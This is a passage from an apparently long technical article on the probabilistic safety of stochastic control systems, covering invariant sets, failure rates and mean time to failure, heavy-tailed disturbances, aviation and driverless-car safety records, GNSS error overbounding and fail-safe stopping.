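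In *A Framework for Safe Probabilistic Invariance Verification of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) avoid searching for absorbing sets, which they describe as an obstacle for earlier methods. They compute lower and upper bounds on the probability that the system stays in a set forever by searching for functions that, much like barrier certificates, satisfy certain inequalities. The upper bound is useful when the system should leave the set, because it limits the probability of getting stuck there.

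### Probabilistic invariant sets

A robust invariant set keeps the system inside with certainty. Gao and colleagues relax this requirement to a chosen probability p. A set is an *N-step probabilistic invariant set* at level p if, from every state in it, some policy keeps the system in the set for N steps with probability at least p. In the *infinite-horizon* version, the policy must keep the system there forever with probability at least p.

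From each starting state, the system must stay within the set of starting states with probability at least p, which is stricter than requiring it to stay within some larger safe set with that probability. The algorithm therefore works in rounds. In each round, it computes the highest probability of staying in the current set from each state, then removes the states where this probability is below p. It stops when a round removes no states.

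One of their examples is a robot on a grid of 16 cells, some of which contain obstacles. The robot can face four directions, so there are 64 states. When it drives forward, it goes straight with probability 0.8 and drifts left or right with probability 0.1 each. It can also drive backwards, or turn left or right and then drive. One cell is absorbing. With p = 0.9, the first round removed two states, which have the robot in the same cell facing east or west. The second round removed nothing. From each remaining state, the robot has at least a 90% chance of never hitting an obstacle or entering a removed state.

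Gao and colleagues also state that every infinite-horizon set with p above zero contains a robust invariant set. For compact safe sets, this agrees with the existence theorem for absorbing sets in the section on unbounded noise. But their theorem doesn't require compactness, and without it the claim is false. The vehicle that drifts away from a wall is a counterexample. From every positive distance, it has more than a 50% chance of never hitting the wall, so the set of all positive distances is an infinite-horizon set at level 0.5. It contains no robust invariant set, since a large enough gust could push the vehicle into the wall from anywhere. The proof relies on a state where the survival probability is highest, but no such state exists here because the probability keeps rising with distance.

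A simpler construction has been suggested for continuous states. It starts with a robust invariant set and adds every safe state from which some input leads into that set on the next step with probability at least p. The result is an infinite-horizon set at level p, though usually not the largest one.

### Numerical errors

Over a finite horizon, a computer can find the highest survival probability by *dynamic programming*, which works backwards from the end of the mission. With no steps left, the probability is 1 in every safe state. At each earlier step, the program chooses for each safe state the input that gives the highest expected survival probability one step later, counting unsafe states as zero.

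With continuous states, the program needs a grid, and every step adds an error. Gao and colleagues bound the total error over N steps by

4 × N × (size of the safe set) × L × (grid spacing),

where L limits how quickly the probability density of the next state can change. In the lane, the size is 2 and L is about 6, so the bound grows by about 48 times the grid spacing per step. To guarantee an error below one percentage point, the program would need about 350 million cells for an hour and 250 billion for 30 days. The actual error may be much smaller, but this bound can't guarantee anything over an infinite horizon, however fine the grid.

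A finer grid doesn't always solve the problem. The lane with proportional noise can be divided into equal cells, each represented by its midpoint. If the number of cells is odd, one midpoint lies in the middle of the lane, where there is no noise, so the model has an absorbing state. If the number is even, every midpoint has some noise, and the model has a tiny chance of leaving the lane from every cell. Eventual failure is then certain in the model, even with a trillion cells. Over any practical mission, the two models would give almost the same failure probability.

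Another difficulty with the infinite-horizon calculation is that its equation can have more than one solution. The probability of staying safe forever equals its expected value one step later under the best input, but a function that is zero everywhere also satisfies this equation. Gao and colleagues therefore look for the largest solution that never exceeds 1, using an optimization that can be much harder than the one for a finite horizon. For a system with finitely many states and a fixed policy, the reach-then-stay split removes the ambiguity. Once the probability is set to 1 on the largest absorbing subset of the safe set and 0 on the unsafe states, the equations for the other states have exactly one solution.

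## Failure rates and mean time to failure

If a system is certain to fail eventually, a designer can still ask how soon. The *failure rate* is the probability of failure per unit of time, given no failure so far. The *mean time to failure* is the expected time until the system first leaves the safe set. In the running example, the failure rate is 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ per step, or about 2.1% per hour. The mean time to failure is one divided by the failure rate, or 1.74 million steps (about 48 hours).

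This calculation is easy because the risk is the same on every step. In most systems the risk depends on the current state, but the failure rate still usually settles to a constant.

### Why the failure rate settles

Suppose a vehicle can be near the middle of its lane, near the edge, or out of the lane. The table gives the probability of each move in one step.

| From | To middle | To edge | Out |
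|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Edge | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

If a large number of these vehicles, each on its own road, start with 90% in the middle and 10% at the edge, then after one step 89.1% are in the middle (0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.45), 9.9% are at the edge (0.9 × 0.06 + 0.1 × 0.45), and 1% have left the lane. The survivors are again split 90 to 10, so 1% of them will fail on the next step, and the same happens on every step after that. A distribution that the survivors keep in this way is called *quasi-stationary*.

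The general method uses the matrix of transition probabilities between safe states. Here its rows are (0.94, 0.06) and (0.45, 0.45). The quasi-stationary distribution μ = (0.9, 0.1) satisfies μQ = 0.99μ, where Q is this matrix. In other words, μ is a left eigenvector of Q with eigenvalue 0.99. The eigenvalues of Q are the solutions of

(0.94 − λ)(0.45 − λ) = 0.06 × 0.45,

which are 0.99 and 0.40. The failure rate is one minus the larger one.

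The smaller eigenvalue determines how quickly the system settles. If all the vehicles start in the middle, the failure probabilities on the first five steps are 0, 0.60%, 0.84%, 0.94% and 0.97%. Each step multiplies the gap to 1% by about 0.40/0.99.

*Quasi-Stationary Distributions for Stochastic Approximation Algorithms with constant step size* (2013) gives the general theorem for finitely many states. If the system can get from every safe state to every other without failing, it has exactly one quasi-stationary distribution. The theorem also states that the survivors approach this distribution from any start, but that requires movement between the safe states to be aperiodic, a condition the paper leaves out. For example, if vehicles in the middle always moved to the edge, and vehicles at the edge never stayed there, the survivors would alternate between the two and the failure rate would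 never settle.

If the system starts from the quasi-stationary distribution, the probability of surviving k steps in this example is exactly 0.99ᵏ. *Entropy of absorbed Markov chains* (2019) proves that the time of failure is then also independent of how the system fails. If the vehicle could leave its lane on either side, knowing when it failed would not help predict which side it left from.

The mean time to failure also follows from the table. It is one step plus the average of the mean times from the possible next states, with a mean time of zero once the vehicle is out of the lane:

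m(middle) = 1 + 0.94 m(middle) + 0.06 m(edge)

m(edge) = 1 + 0.45 m(middle) + 0.45 m(edge).

The mean time to failure is about 102 steps starting from the middle and 85 starting from the edge. Its average over the quasi-stationary distribution is exactly 100 steps, which is one divided by the failure rate.

### Walking machines that rarely fall

Byl and Tedrake (2009) used this method in *Metastable Walking Machines* to study robots walking on uneven ground. They argue that walking is *metastable*, a term physicists use for a state that lasts a long time but is certain to end. Such a robot is not stable, because it will eventually fall, but calling it unstable would misleadingly suggest that it falls quickly.

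Their simplest model is a wheel with eight spokes and no rim, which rolls downhill from spoke to spoke. On a constant slope of 8 degrees, it settles into a steady speed and rolls forever. To model rough ground, they drew a new slope for each step from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 8 degrees and a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees. The wheel fails if it is too slow to get over the next spoke.

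The model divides the wheel's possible speeds into 250 values, adds a failed state, and gives the probability of every transition. The failed state contributes an eigenvalue of exactly 1 to the transition matrix, so the failure rate comes from the second-largest eigenvalue. This was 0.999998446, which gives a mean of about 640,000 steps before the wheel stops. The third-largest was about 0.5, so the influence of the starting speed roughly halves with each step, and the mean time to failure is almost the same from every starting speed. Most failures happen when a wheel rolling at an ordinary speed meets one very unfavorable slope, rather than when it has already slowed down.

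Byl and Tedrake truncated the slopes at 10 degrees from the mean, so the disturbance is bounded. But according to their formula for the speed, a single step at the lower limit, 2 degrees uphill, is still enough to stop a wheel rolling at its usual speed.

Their second model has two rigid legs joined at a hip and walks down a slope averaging 4 degrees. When the slope varied with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, the model took about 180,000 steps on average before falling. With the mass distributed differently in its legs, it took only about 20 on the same terrain, although both versions can walk forever on a constant slope. For a standard deviation of 1 degree, the paper gives the first version's mean as 390 steps in one place and about 20 in another.

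Dividing the speeds into a grid adds some noise to the model, so the calculated times are only approximate. For times above about 10¹⁴ steps, the second eigenvalue is too close to 1 for ordinary computer arithmetic to measure the difference. The grid also becomes too large for robots with many joints, for which Byl and Tedrake suggest reinforcement learning. If a robot receives a reward of 1 for every step before it falls, its expected total reward is its mean time to failure, which a learning algorithm can estimate without a model of the robot. *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion* (2019) later applied the eigenvalue method to walking policies trained with reinforcement learning.

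### How the mean time depends on the noise

For diffusions, there is a general law for weak noise. Suppose the drift always pushes the state downhill on a landscape V:

dx = −V′(x)dt + s dW.

The state starts at the bottom of a valley and fails when it reaches the edge. Let ΔV be the height of the lowest point on the edge above the bottom. As the noise strength s tends to zero, the mean time to failure grows roughly as

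e^(2ΔV/s²).

*Statistical mechanics of spontaneous behavior* (2026) derives this from the theory that Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell developed in the 1970s. For the state to follow a path φ out of the valley, the noise has to supply the velocity that the drift does not, which is φ̇ + V′(φ). Half the integral of this velocity squared over time is called the action of the path, and the probability of the path falls like e^(−action/s²). The path with the smallest action is the reverse of the one the state would follow back down without noise. Along it φ̇ = V′, so half the squared velocity is 2V′φ̇, which integrates to 2ΔV.

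In the lane example, a controller that always steers towards the middle at its maximum speed U gives V = U|x|, so the markings are at height U. With s² = 0.4, the law gives a mean time of roughly e^(5U). The exact formula in the section on diffusions contains the same exponential and gives a mean of 70 days for U = 4. Halving the noise variance raises this to about 47 million years.

The law gives only the exponential growth, so it estimates actual times poorly. *Large Deviation Theory for Parameter Estimation in Simple Neuron Models* (2017) warns that the factors it leaves out can strongly bias the result. For U = 4, the law's estimate of e²⁰ seconds is about 15 years, which is 80 times the exact mean. The law also assumes Gaussian noise, and failure times under heavy-tailed noise follow a different law.

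Weak noise also leads to a constant failure rate. *Exit event from a metastable state and Eyring-Kramers law* (2018) describes a result by Martin Day that the exit time approaches an exponential distribution as the noise vanishes, whatever the starting state. This happens because the state returns to the bottom of the valley much faster than it escapes, so its starting point stops affecting when it escapes.

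### Numerical targets in safety standards

Aviation guidance uses failure rates to define how unlikely an accident has to be. A *catastrophic* failure condition, which would typically destroy the aircraft and kill most people on board, has to be "extremely improbable". According to Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, in European guidance for large aircraft this means an average probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

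This limit applies to each failure condition separately, not to the whole aircraft. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* explains how regulators derived it. In the 1970s, there were about four accidents per million flight hours worldwide, and regulators attributed about a tenth of them to aircraft systems. They set a target of less than one such accident per 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, which leaves 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

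The limit is also an average. MathPages' *Probability for Regulatory Requirements* defines it as the average probability of the failure condition over all the flights in an aircraft's life, divided by the average flight length, so some flights can be riskier than others. Suppose an accident requires both a main system and its backup to fail. The main system fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the backup fails unnoticed at 10⁻⁵ per hour, and mechanics check the backup every 200 hours. The average risk is about 10⁻⁹ per hour, but just before a check it is twice that.

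Engineers can't rely on small probabilities alone. According to Sassofia, they also have to assume that any single component can fail during a flight, however unlikely that is. The design has to prevent such a failure from being catastrophic.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. At the highest level, a safety function that works continuously must have an average rate of dangerous failures below 10⁻⁸ per hour. A function that is rarely needed, such as an emergency shutdown, must instead have an average probability below 10⁻⁴ of failing when needed. Both limits apply to a single safety function, and a factory or train may depend on many.

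### How much testing a target requires

Suppose a system has a constant failure rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). If it does so, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is the value of λ for which this probability is 5%:

λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

To demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a system has to run for about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years, without failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the test would still take 34 years.

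A system that only just meets the target would probably fail this test, because it has a 5% chance of getting through 3 billion hours without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, a system needs a true failure rate about 28 times lower than the target.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also considered a possible shortcut in which several teams write separate programs for the same task and a voting system combines the outputs. If the programs failed independently, a designer could multiply their failure probabilities and get a very small number. But different programs can fail on the same difficult inputs, and showing that they almost never do would take as much testing as the original problem.

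Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They found that a program that has run for t hours without a failure has only a 50% chance of working for another t hours, if the engineers have no other evidence and considered all failure rates equally plausible beforehand. To justify much more confidence, the engineers need strong evidence from somewhere other than testing.

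In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the calculation to self-driving cars. The death rate on American roads was about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving fleet was at least as safe would take 275 million miles of driving without a death. Kalra and Paddock estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover this distance.

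### The record of driverless cars

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has since driven almost exactly that far. Its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This does not pass Kalra and Paddock's test, because there has been at least one death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a news report from Arizona, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled. One fatal crash in 271.3 million miles gives an upper limit of about 1.75 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of fatal crashes alone.

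The record is too short to show whether Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. The test also counts every death in a crash that involves a Waymo car, whoever caused it, and the comparison figure covers all types of road.

For more common crashes, the evidence is much stronger. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 3 crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. With so few crashes, the exact rate is uncertain, but even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, about 0.03 per million miles, is far below the human rate.

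These are Waymo's own figures, though it publishes the data behind them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, did a separate study with data from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver in that period and had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The study counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher.

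Researchers had to read the crash reports and decide which ones to count, because companies have to report many minor incidents that human drivers don't. Their study, *Rise of the machines*, calls this method unsustainable as the number of driverless cars grows. Only Waymo's crash rate can be compared with that of human drivers, because companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and no other company publishes its driverless mileage.

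Even Waymo's record is far too short to demonstrate the aviation target. At an average of 25 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles is about 11 million hours. With no failures, that would demonstrate only that the rate is below about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is almost 300 times the aviation limit. In an earlier update, Waymo reported driving over 4 million miles a week. At 4 million a week, its fleet would need about 360 years to drive the required 3 billion hours.

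### What a single number hides

Many failures happen long before the mean time to failure. At a constant failure rate, 63% of systems fail before the mean. In the running example, the mean is 48 hours, but half of all vehicles fail within 34 hours and a tenth within about 5 hours.

The mean can also hide a high risk of early failure. Suppose 5% of vehicles have an assembly fault that makes them leave the lane almost immediately, and the rest last 51 hours on average. The overall mean is still about 48 hours, but the probability of failing in the first hour rises from 2% to almost 7%. In the three-state example, starting at the edge instead of in the middle reduces the mean by only 16%, but raises the risk of failing on the first step from zero to 10%. If 99% of systems failed within a minute and the rest never failed, the mean time to failure would be infinite.

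Mean times to failure also make improvements hard to compare. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate, but the same increase from 750,000 to a million reduces it by only a quarter. Waymo reports crashes per mile instead of miles per crash for this reason.

A rate that seems low for one system can be high for a fleet. If 1,000 vehicles like the one in the running example drive at the same time, the first will leave its lane after about three minutes on average. A million cars that each drive for an hour a day and fail at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would have about one failure every 1,000 days. These figures assume that the vehicles fail independently. If they share a software fault, many could fail on the same day.

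A constant failure rate also requires that conditions don't change. Suppose storms raise the standard deviation of the noise in the running example from 0.2 to 0.25 1% of the time. The failure rate during a storm is about 110 times as high as in calm weather, so storms cause just over half of all failures. An engineer who tests the vehicle only in calm weather will underestimate its average failure rate by about half.

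Driverless cars face the same problem when they start driving in new places. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, in cities with little snow. In May 2026, as the Arizona report notes, the company paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites. The software also changes, but Waymo combines the miles driven by all past versions because separating them would leave too little data for each. The combined rate describes the fleet's past record, and a new version could be safer or more dangerous.

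## Heavy-tailed disturbances and Gaussian safety margins

The 48-hour mean time to failure in the running example depends on how steeply the Gaussian tail falls. If large disturbances are more common than under a Gaussian with the same standard deviation, the vehicle can fail thousands of times sooner.

A disturbance is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds a level x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−cx), however small c is. Often the probability falls like a power of x:

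P(|w| > x) ≈ C/x^α.

The exponent α is the *tail index*, and a lower index means a heavier tail. The mean of |w|ᵖ is finite if p is below α and infinite if p is above it. A disturbance with index 3 therefore has a finite variance, but the mean of w⁴ is infinite. Physical limits may cut off such a tail, but often only far outside the safe set.

### The running example with a heavier tail

*Student's t distribution* is bell-shaped like a Gaussian, but its tail index equals a parameter called the degrees of freedom. Suppose the lane disturbance follows a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled so that its standard deviation is still 0.2. The probability that it exceeds k standard deviations in either direction is

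(2/π)(arctan(1/k) − k/(1 + k²)),

which is close to 0.42/k³ when k is large.

| Size of disturbance | Gaussian | Student t |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1 standard deviation | 32% | 18% |
| Over 2 | 4.6% | 4.1% |
| Over 3 | 0.27% | 1.4% |
| Over 5 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.2 × 10⁻³ |
| Over 10 | 1.5 × 10⁻²³ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

With the markings five standard deviations from the middle, replacing Gaussian disturbances with heavy-tailed ones reduces the mean time to failure from 48 hours to 31 seconds. A different steering policy can't lengthen this time, because aiming for the middle is still the best policy. The certificate x²⁴ from the section on supermartingales gives no bound here, because the mean of w²⁴ is infinite.

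On most steps, though, the Student t noise is milder than the Gaussian. An engineer who checked only how often the disturbance exceeds one or two standard deviations would conclude that the vehicle was safer under the Student t noise.

Doubling the lane width divides the failure probability by about 4 × 10¹⁶ under Gaussian noise, but by only 7.7 under the Student t noise, with which the vehicle still fails after four minutes on average.

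### One large shock

The shape of the tail also affects how failures happen when several disturbances add up. Suppose the controller misses a step, so that two disturbances accumulate, and the vehicle fails if they add up to ten standard deviations. With Gaussian noise, two disturbances of five standard deviations each are about 70 billion times as likely as one of ten and one of zero. With the Student t noise, one of ten and one of zero are 45 times as likely as two of five.

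If independent disturbances have power-law tails, the probability that the sum of n of them exceeds a very high level is about n times the probability that a single one does. Failure therefore usually comes from one large shock, with little warning. Under Gaussian noise, a vehicle that corrects its position gradually tends to drift outwards over several steps before it fails, which a monitor may detect, but under heavy-tailed noise it tends to fail from an ordinary position.

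### Exit times when the noise can jump

Imkeller and Pavlyukevich (2004), in *First exit times of solutions of non-linear stochastic differential equations*, prove a continuous-time version of this principle. As in the section on failure rates, the drift pushes the state down into a valley V, but the noise is now a *Lévy process* L, which has independent increments like Brownian motion but can also jump:

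dX = −V′(X)dt + ε dL.

Their process combines Brownian motion with jumps whose tail index α is between 0 and 2. In each direction, jumps larger than y arrive at a rate of 1/(αy^α). If the bottom of the valley is at 0 and the safe set runs from −b to a, the mean exit time for small ε is approximately

(α/ε^α) / (1/a^α + 1/b^α).

Under heavy-tailed noise, the mean exit time depends on the distances to the valley's two edges but not on the height of its sides, whereas under Gaussian noise it grows exponentially with that height.

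The proof splits the jumps into small and large ones. Between large jumps, the small jumps and the Brownian motion barely disturb the state, which slides back towards the bottom in a time proportional to ln(1/ε). The average wait between large jumps is much longer, at (α/2)ε^(−α/2) time units. The state is therefore almost always near the bottom when a large jump arrives, and it leaves the safe set only if the jump is longer than the distance to the edge. The mean exit time is one divided by the rate of jumps that long.

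In the lane, a and b are both 1, so with α = 1.5 and ε = 0.01 the formula gives an exit time of 750 seconds. Halving ε raises this to 2,121 seconds, a factor of 2.8, and the factor is less than four for any α below 2. Under Gaussian noise, halving ε multiplies the exponent in the exit time by four. Steering harder also raises that exponent by making the valley deeper, but it has almost no effect against large jumps because the vehicle is already near the middle when they come.

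The formula holds in the limit of weak noise, so it may be inaccurate for noise of ordinary strength. It also doesn't cover the Student t noise above, whose index is 3, though Imkeller and Pavlyukevich say their approach extends to other heavy-tailed processes. Their motivation came from the climate, since Greenland ice cores record sudden warmings of 5 to 10°C within a few decades during the last glacial period. An earlier analysis of the cores found a jump component with an index of about 1.75.

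### Errors in satellite navigation

A satellite-navigation (GNSS) receiver calculates its position from its measured distances to several satellites. Signal reflections off buildings and errors in the satellites' reported orbits and clocks can cause large errors in these distances. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-Tailed GNSS Measurement Errors*, analyzed an hour of measurements from urban Hong Kong. They used 4,562 errors from satellites low in the sky, where they expected heavy tails, so the sample isn't typical of all satellites. A Gaussian fitted to the middle 95% of the errors matched that range well but badly underestimated how often errors exceeded about 1.5 meters in one direction or 2 meters in the other.

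Engineers handle such errors by *overbounding*, which means replacing the error distribution with a simpler one, usually a wider Gaussian, that gives at least as much probability to errors beyond any given size. The error in the receiver's position is a weighted sum of the distance errors. In 2000, Bruce DeCleene proved that overbounds on independent errors combine to overbound their sum if all the distributions are symmetric and have a single peak. Commercial aviation now uses overbounding, according to *High-Integrity Modeling of Nonstationary Noise Processes for GNSS/INS Integration*.

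Real errors often aren't symmetric. *Wide-Sense CDF Overbounding for GNSS Integrity* (Maliet, Mimouni and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirements that error distributions be symmetric and have a single peak by enlarging the final bound on the position error. At the running example's failure probability of 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, the bound grows by 14% with ten independent sources of error and by 84% with 100.

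Overbounds can be very conservative. For the Hong Kong data, a standard method produced a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3.54 meters, shifted outwards by 4.5 meters. The receiver's actual vertical errors averaged 0.41 meters and never exceeded 2.89 meters. Li and colleagues designed an overbound that follows the middle of the data more closely, which reduced the resulting limit on vertical error by 48% on average.

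However, both overbounds have Gaussian tails. The limit is supposed to fail with probability at most 10⁻⁹, but 4,562 samples provide little evidence about probabilities below about 1 in 4,600, which is over 200,000 times higher than 10⁻⁹. Inside GNSS's *Can Analytical Techniques Guarantee That GNSS Errors Are Bounded Under Rare Conditions?* calls it "very optimistic" to assume that unobserved errors are rarer than a Gaussian tail implies. It adds that errors from different satellites are almost never independent, because nearby signals pass through the same atmosphere and reflect off the same surroundings.

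Maliet and colleagues acknowledge that a Gaussian tail eventually falls below any heavy tail, so in practice engineers require the overbound to hold only up to some very large error. In the running example, a Gaussian 1.7 times as wide as the Student t noise covers it out to five standard deviations. At ten, that Gaussian underestimates the probability of a larger disturbance by a factor of about 100,000. Covering the noise down to a probability of 10⁻⁹ would take a Gaussian 123 times as wide as the noise.

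### Twenty-five standard deviations

In August 2007, a Goldman Sachs hedge fund had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. The bank's chief financial officer, David Viniar, said that it had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* that a 25-standard-deviation daily loss would happen about once in 10¹³⁵ years under a Gaussian distribution.

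A power-law tail can make a 25-standard-deviation loss much more than 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely as a Gaussian tail would. Heavy tails therefore can't be ruled out as an explanation by arguing, as some have, that a 10¹⁰⁰-fold increase would make no practical difference. If daily returns followed the Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a loss that large would happen about once in 300 years. Several in a row would still be extraordinary if the days were independent, but large market moves tend to cluster.

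Viniar's figure was a remark to a newspaper, not a published measurement. *WARNING* (2010), a paper on financial modeling, gives a better-documented example from the same month, in which a trading strategy lost about 25% in three days. Based on the strategy's 2006 volatility and an assumed level of borrowing, this was a seven-standard-deviation loss. Such a loss would happen once in 6.4 billion years if three-day returns were Gaussian, and about once in 20 years if they followed the same Student t distribution.

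A single event this extreme is strong evidence against the Gaussian model. Partners at Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998, blamed a "10 sigma" event. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) uses Bayes' rule to compare the Gaussian with a Student t distribution, based on how probable such an event is under each. If an analyst initially considers the Gaussian a billion times as likely to be correct, then after one ten-standard-deviation loss, the Student t is over 27 billion times as likely to be correct as the Gaussian.

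### Wider margins

A simple response to heavy tails is to double or triple the assumed standard deviation. *When the uncertainty about the model is higher than the uncertainty* questions this with the example of the stock market crash of October 19, 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%, reportedly a 20-standard-deviation event. Even with a standard deviation three times as large, a Gaussian model would predict such a fall only once in about 300 million years.

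*Chebyshev's inequality* bounds the probability that a disturbance is at least k standard deviations from its mean by 1/k², whatever the shape of its distribution. A margin of 1/√δ standard deviations is therefore enough to keep the failure probability per step at or below δ. The inequality that Mestres and colleagues use for a single marking gives almost the same margin. The table shows the margin, in standard deviations, that keeps the failure probability at or below 1%.

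| Mission | Gaussian | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 5.14 | 115 | 1,890 |
| One day | 5.70 | 332 | 9,270 |
| 30 days | 6.26 | 1,030 | 50,800 |
| A century | 7.29 | 11,000 | 1.8 million |

With the Student t noise, the margin grows with the cube root of the mission's length. The Chebyshev margin grows with the square root.

Even the Chebyshev margin can fail if the designer must estimate the standard deviation from data. About a quarter of the variance of the Student t noise comes from disturbances beyond five standard deviations, which occur on only 0.3% of steps. A ten-second record has a 72% chance of containing no such disturbances, and records without them underestimate the variance by about a quarter on average. If the tail index is below 2, as in the Lévy noise above, the variance is infinite and Chebyshev's inequality gives no margin.

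### Fitting the tail

*Extreme value theory* offers a way to extrapolate beyond the data. For most common continuous distributions, the amount by which a disturbance exceeds a high threshold t approximately follows a *generalized Pareto distribution*. The probability of exceeding a higher level x is then

P(|w| > x) ≈ P(|w| > t)(1 + ξ(x − t)/β)^(−1/ξ).

The engineer estimates the scale β and the shape ξ from the disturbances above the threshold. For a power-law tail, ξ is one divided by the tail index.

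Inside GNSS describes a study that combined a Gaussian middle with Pareto tails to bound five years of satellite-navigation errors. The combination followed the data much more closely than a single Gaussian and gave a smaller upper bound on the position error.

The extrapolation is very sensitive to ξ. In an hour of the Student t noise, about 500 disturbances exceed three standard deviations. Estimating ξ from those gives a 95% range of roughly 0.22 to 0.45, around a true value of 1/3. For the one-hour mission in the table, the margin estimates then range from about 50 to 280 standard deviations, while the correct value is 115. A lower threshold would provide more data, but the Pareto formula is less accurate closer to the middle of the distribution.

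Pareto tails are also awkward to use in a navigation system. Li and colleagues note that nobody has proved that the combined Gaussian-Pareto bound still holds after several errors are added together. *A recursive overbounding filter for safety-critical navigation systems* states that such bounds are mathematically difficult to build directly into filters that update a position estimate with each new measurement.

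### Quantiles from data

A designer can avoid choosing a distribution by setting the limit from measured disturbances. *Conformal prediction* does this using the ranking argument from the section on real disturbances, that independent draws from the same continuous distribution are equally likely to be the largest. If an engineer records the lane disturbance for 99 hours and takes the largest value as the limit, the chance that a disturbance in the next hour exceeds it is exactly 1%. This holds for any tail, but the limit would typically be about 5.2 standard deviations for the Gaussian and 130 for the Student t.

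The 1% is an average over all possible records. A record that happens to contain no very large disturbance gives a limit that is too low, and it stays too low for as long as the engineer uses it. For a guarantee that holds with confidence 1 − γ in the particular record, Teuwen and colleagues require more than

ln γ / ln(1 − δ)

samples. With 99% confidence and the one-hour allowance of δ = 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, that is about 16.5 million samples, or 19 days of driving. Both methods assume that the recorded disturbances are independent and that future ones follow the same distribution.

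Teuwen and colleagues tested their data-driven filter on the simulated robot in a corridor, with two kinds of non-Gaussian noise, Laplace and Student t with eight degrees of freedom. The filter had to keep the failure probability over 20 steps at or below 10%, with 99% confidence. Over 2,000 runs, the failure rate stayed below 10% and rose towards it as the filter received more samples. It was slightly closer to 10% when the tails were heavier.

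This was a mild test, partly because Laplace tails fall exponentially and so aren't heavy in the sense used here. At a 10% tolerance over 20 steps, the Student t noise with eight degrees of freedom needs a margin only about 18% wider than Gaussian noise does, and with three degrees of freedom the margin would still be only about 50% wider. The differences become large at much smaller failure probabilities.

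Computing time can also be a problem. In another test with a 10% tolerance, Teuwen and colleagues used Gaussian noise but gave the filters only samples of it. They supplied 108,430 samples so that every method had a solution. An earlier conformal method took about half an hour to choose each input because it adds a binary variable to the optimization for every sample. Teuwen and colleagues stopped it after ten steps. Their own filter, which computes the quantiles separately, took 1.3 milliseconds per input and failed in 3.8% of runs.

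Mestres and colleagues also tested a data-driven filter on a real four-legged robot crossing a slanted, slippery ramp one meter wide. They measured the disturbances over 5,000 steps on the course and applied *Hoeffding's inequality*, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true mean. The inequality requires known limits on the effect of each disturbance, so it doesn't cover heavy-tailed noise without changes. The robot stayed on the course in four of five runs with the filter but consistently left it without the filter. Five runs are too few to estimate the failure probability, which could be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%.

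## Fail-safe states and minimal-risk maneuvers

Wider margins make failure rarer, but under unbounded noise a vehicle that keeps driving still leaves its lane eventually. It can avoid this by parking permanently, because gusts cannot push a parked vehicle out of its lane, however heavy-tailed the wind distribution is.

A *fail-safe state* is one, such as being parked, in which the system can remain without further risk of the failure being considered. It forms an absorbing set, as defined in the section on unbounded noise, so a system that reaches it without failing stays safe forever.

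### Failing before stopping

Suppose a vehicle fails at a constant rate f while it drives, and stops for good at a constant rate s. After time t it is still driving with probability e^(−(f+s)t), and during the next short interval dt it fails with probability f dt. Adding this up over all times gives the probability that it fails before it stops:

∫₀^∞ f e^(−(f+s)t) dt = f/(f + s).

In the running example, f is about 0.0206 per hour. If the vehicle stops after an hour on average, s is 1 per hour and the probability that it leaves its lane before stopping is 0.0206/1.0206, or about 2%. The vehicle therefore has about a 98% chance of never leaving its lane, compared with zero if it never stops.

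The stopping maneuver can also go wrong, for instance if the vehicle skids. If each maneuver fails with probability q, the total failure probability becomes

(f + qs)/(f + s).

With q = 1%, this is 3%. Stopping sooner always lowers the total, but never below q.

But most vehicles have to drive again. If a vehicle restarts after every stop, each trip carries the same risk, and eventual failure is again certain. At a 3% risk of failure per trip, half of all vehicles fail within 23 trips. The table shows the running example with different stopping rates.

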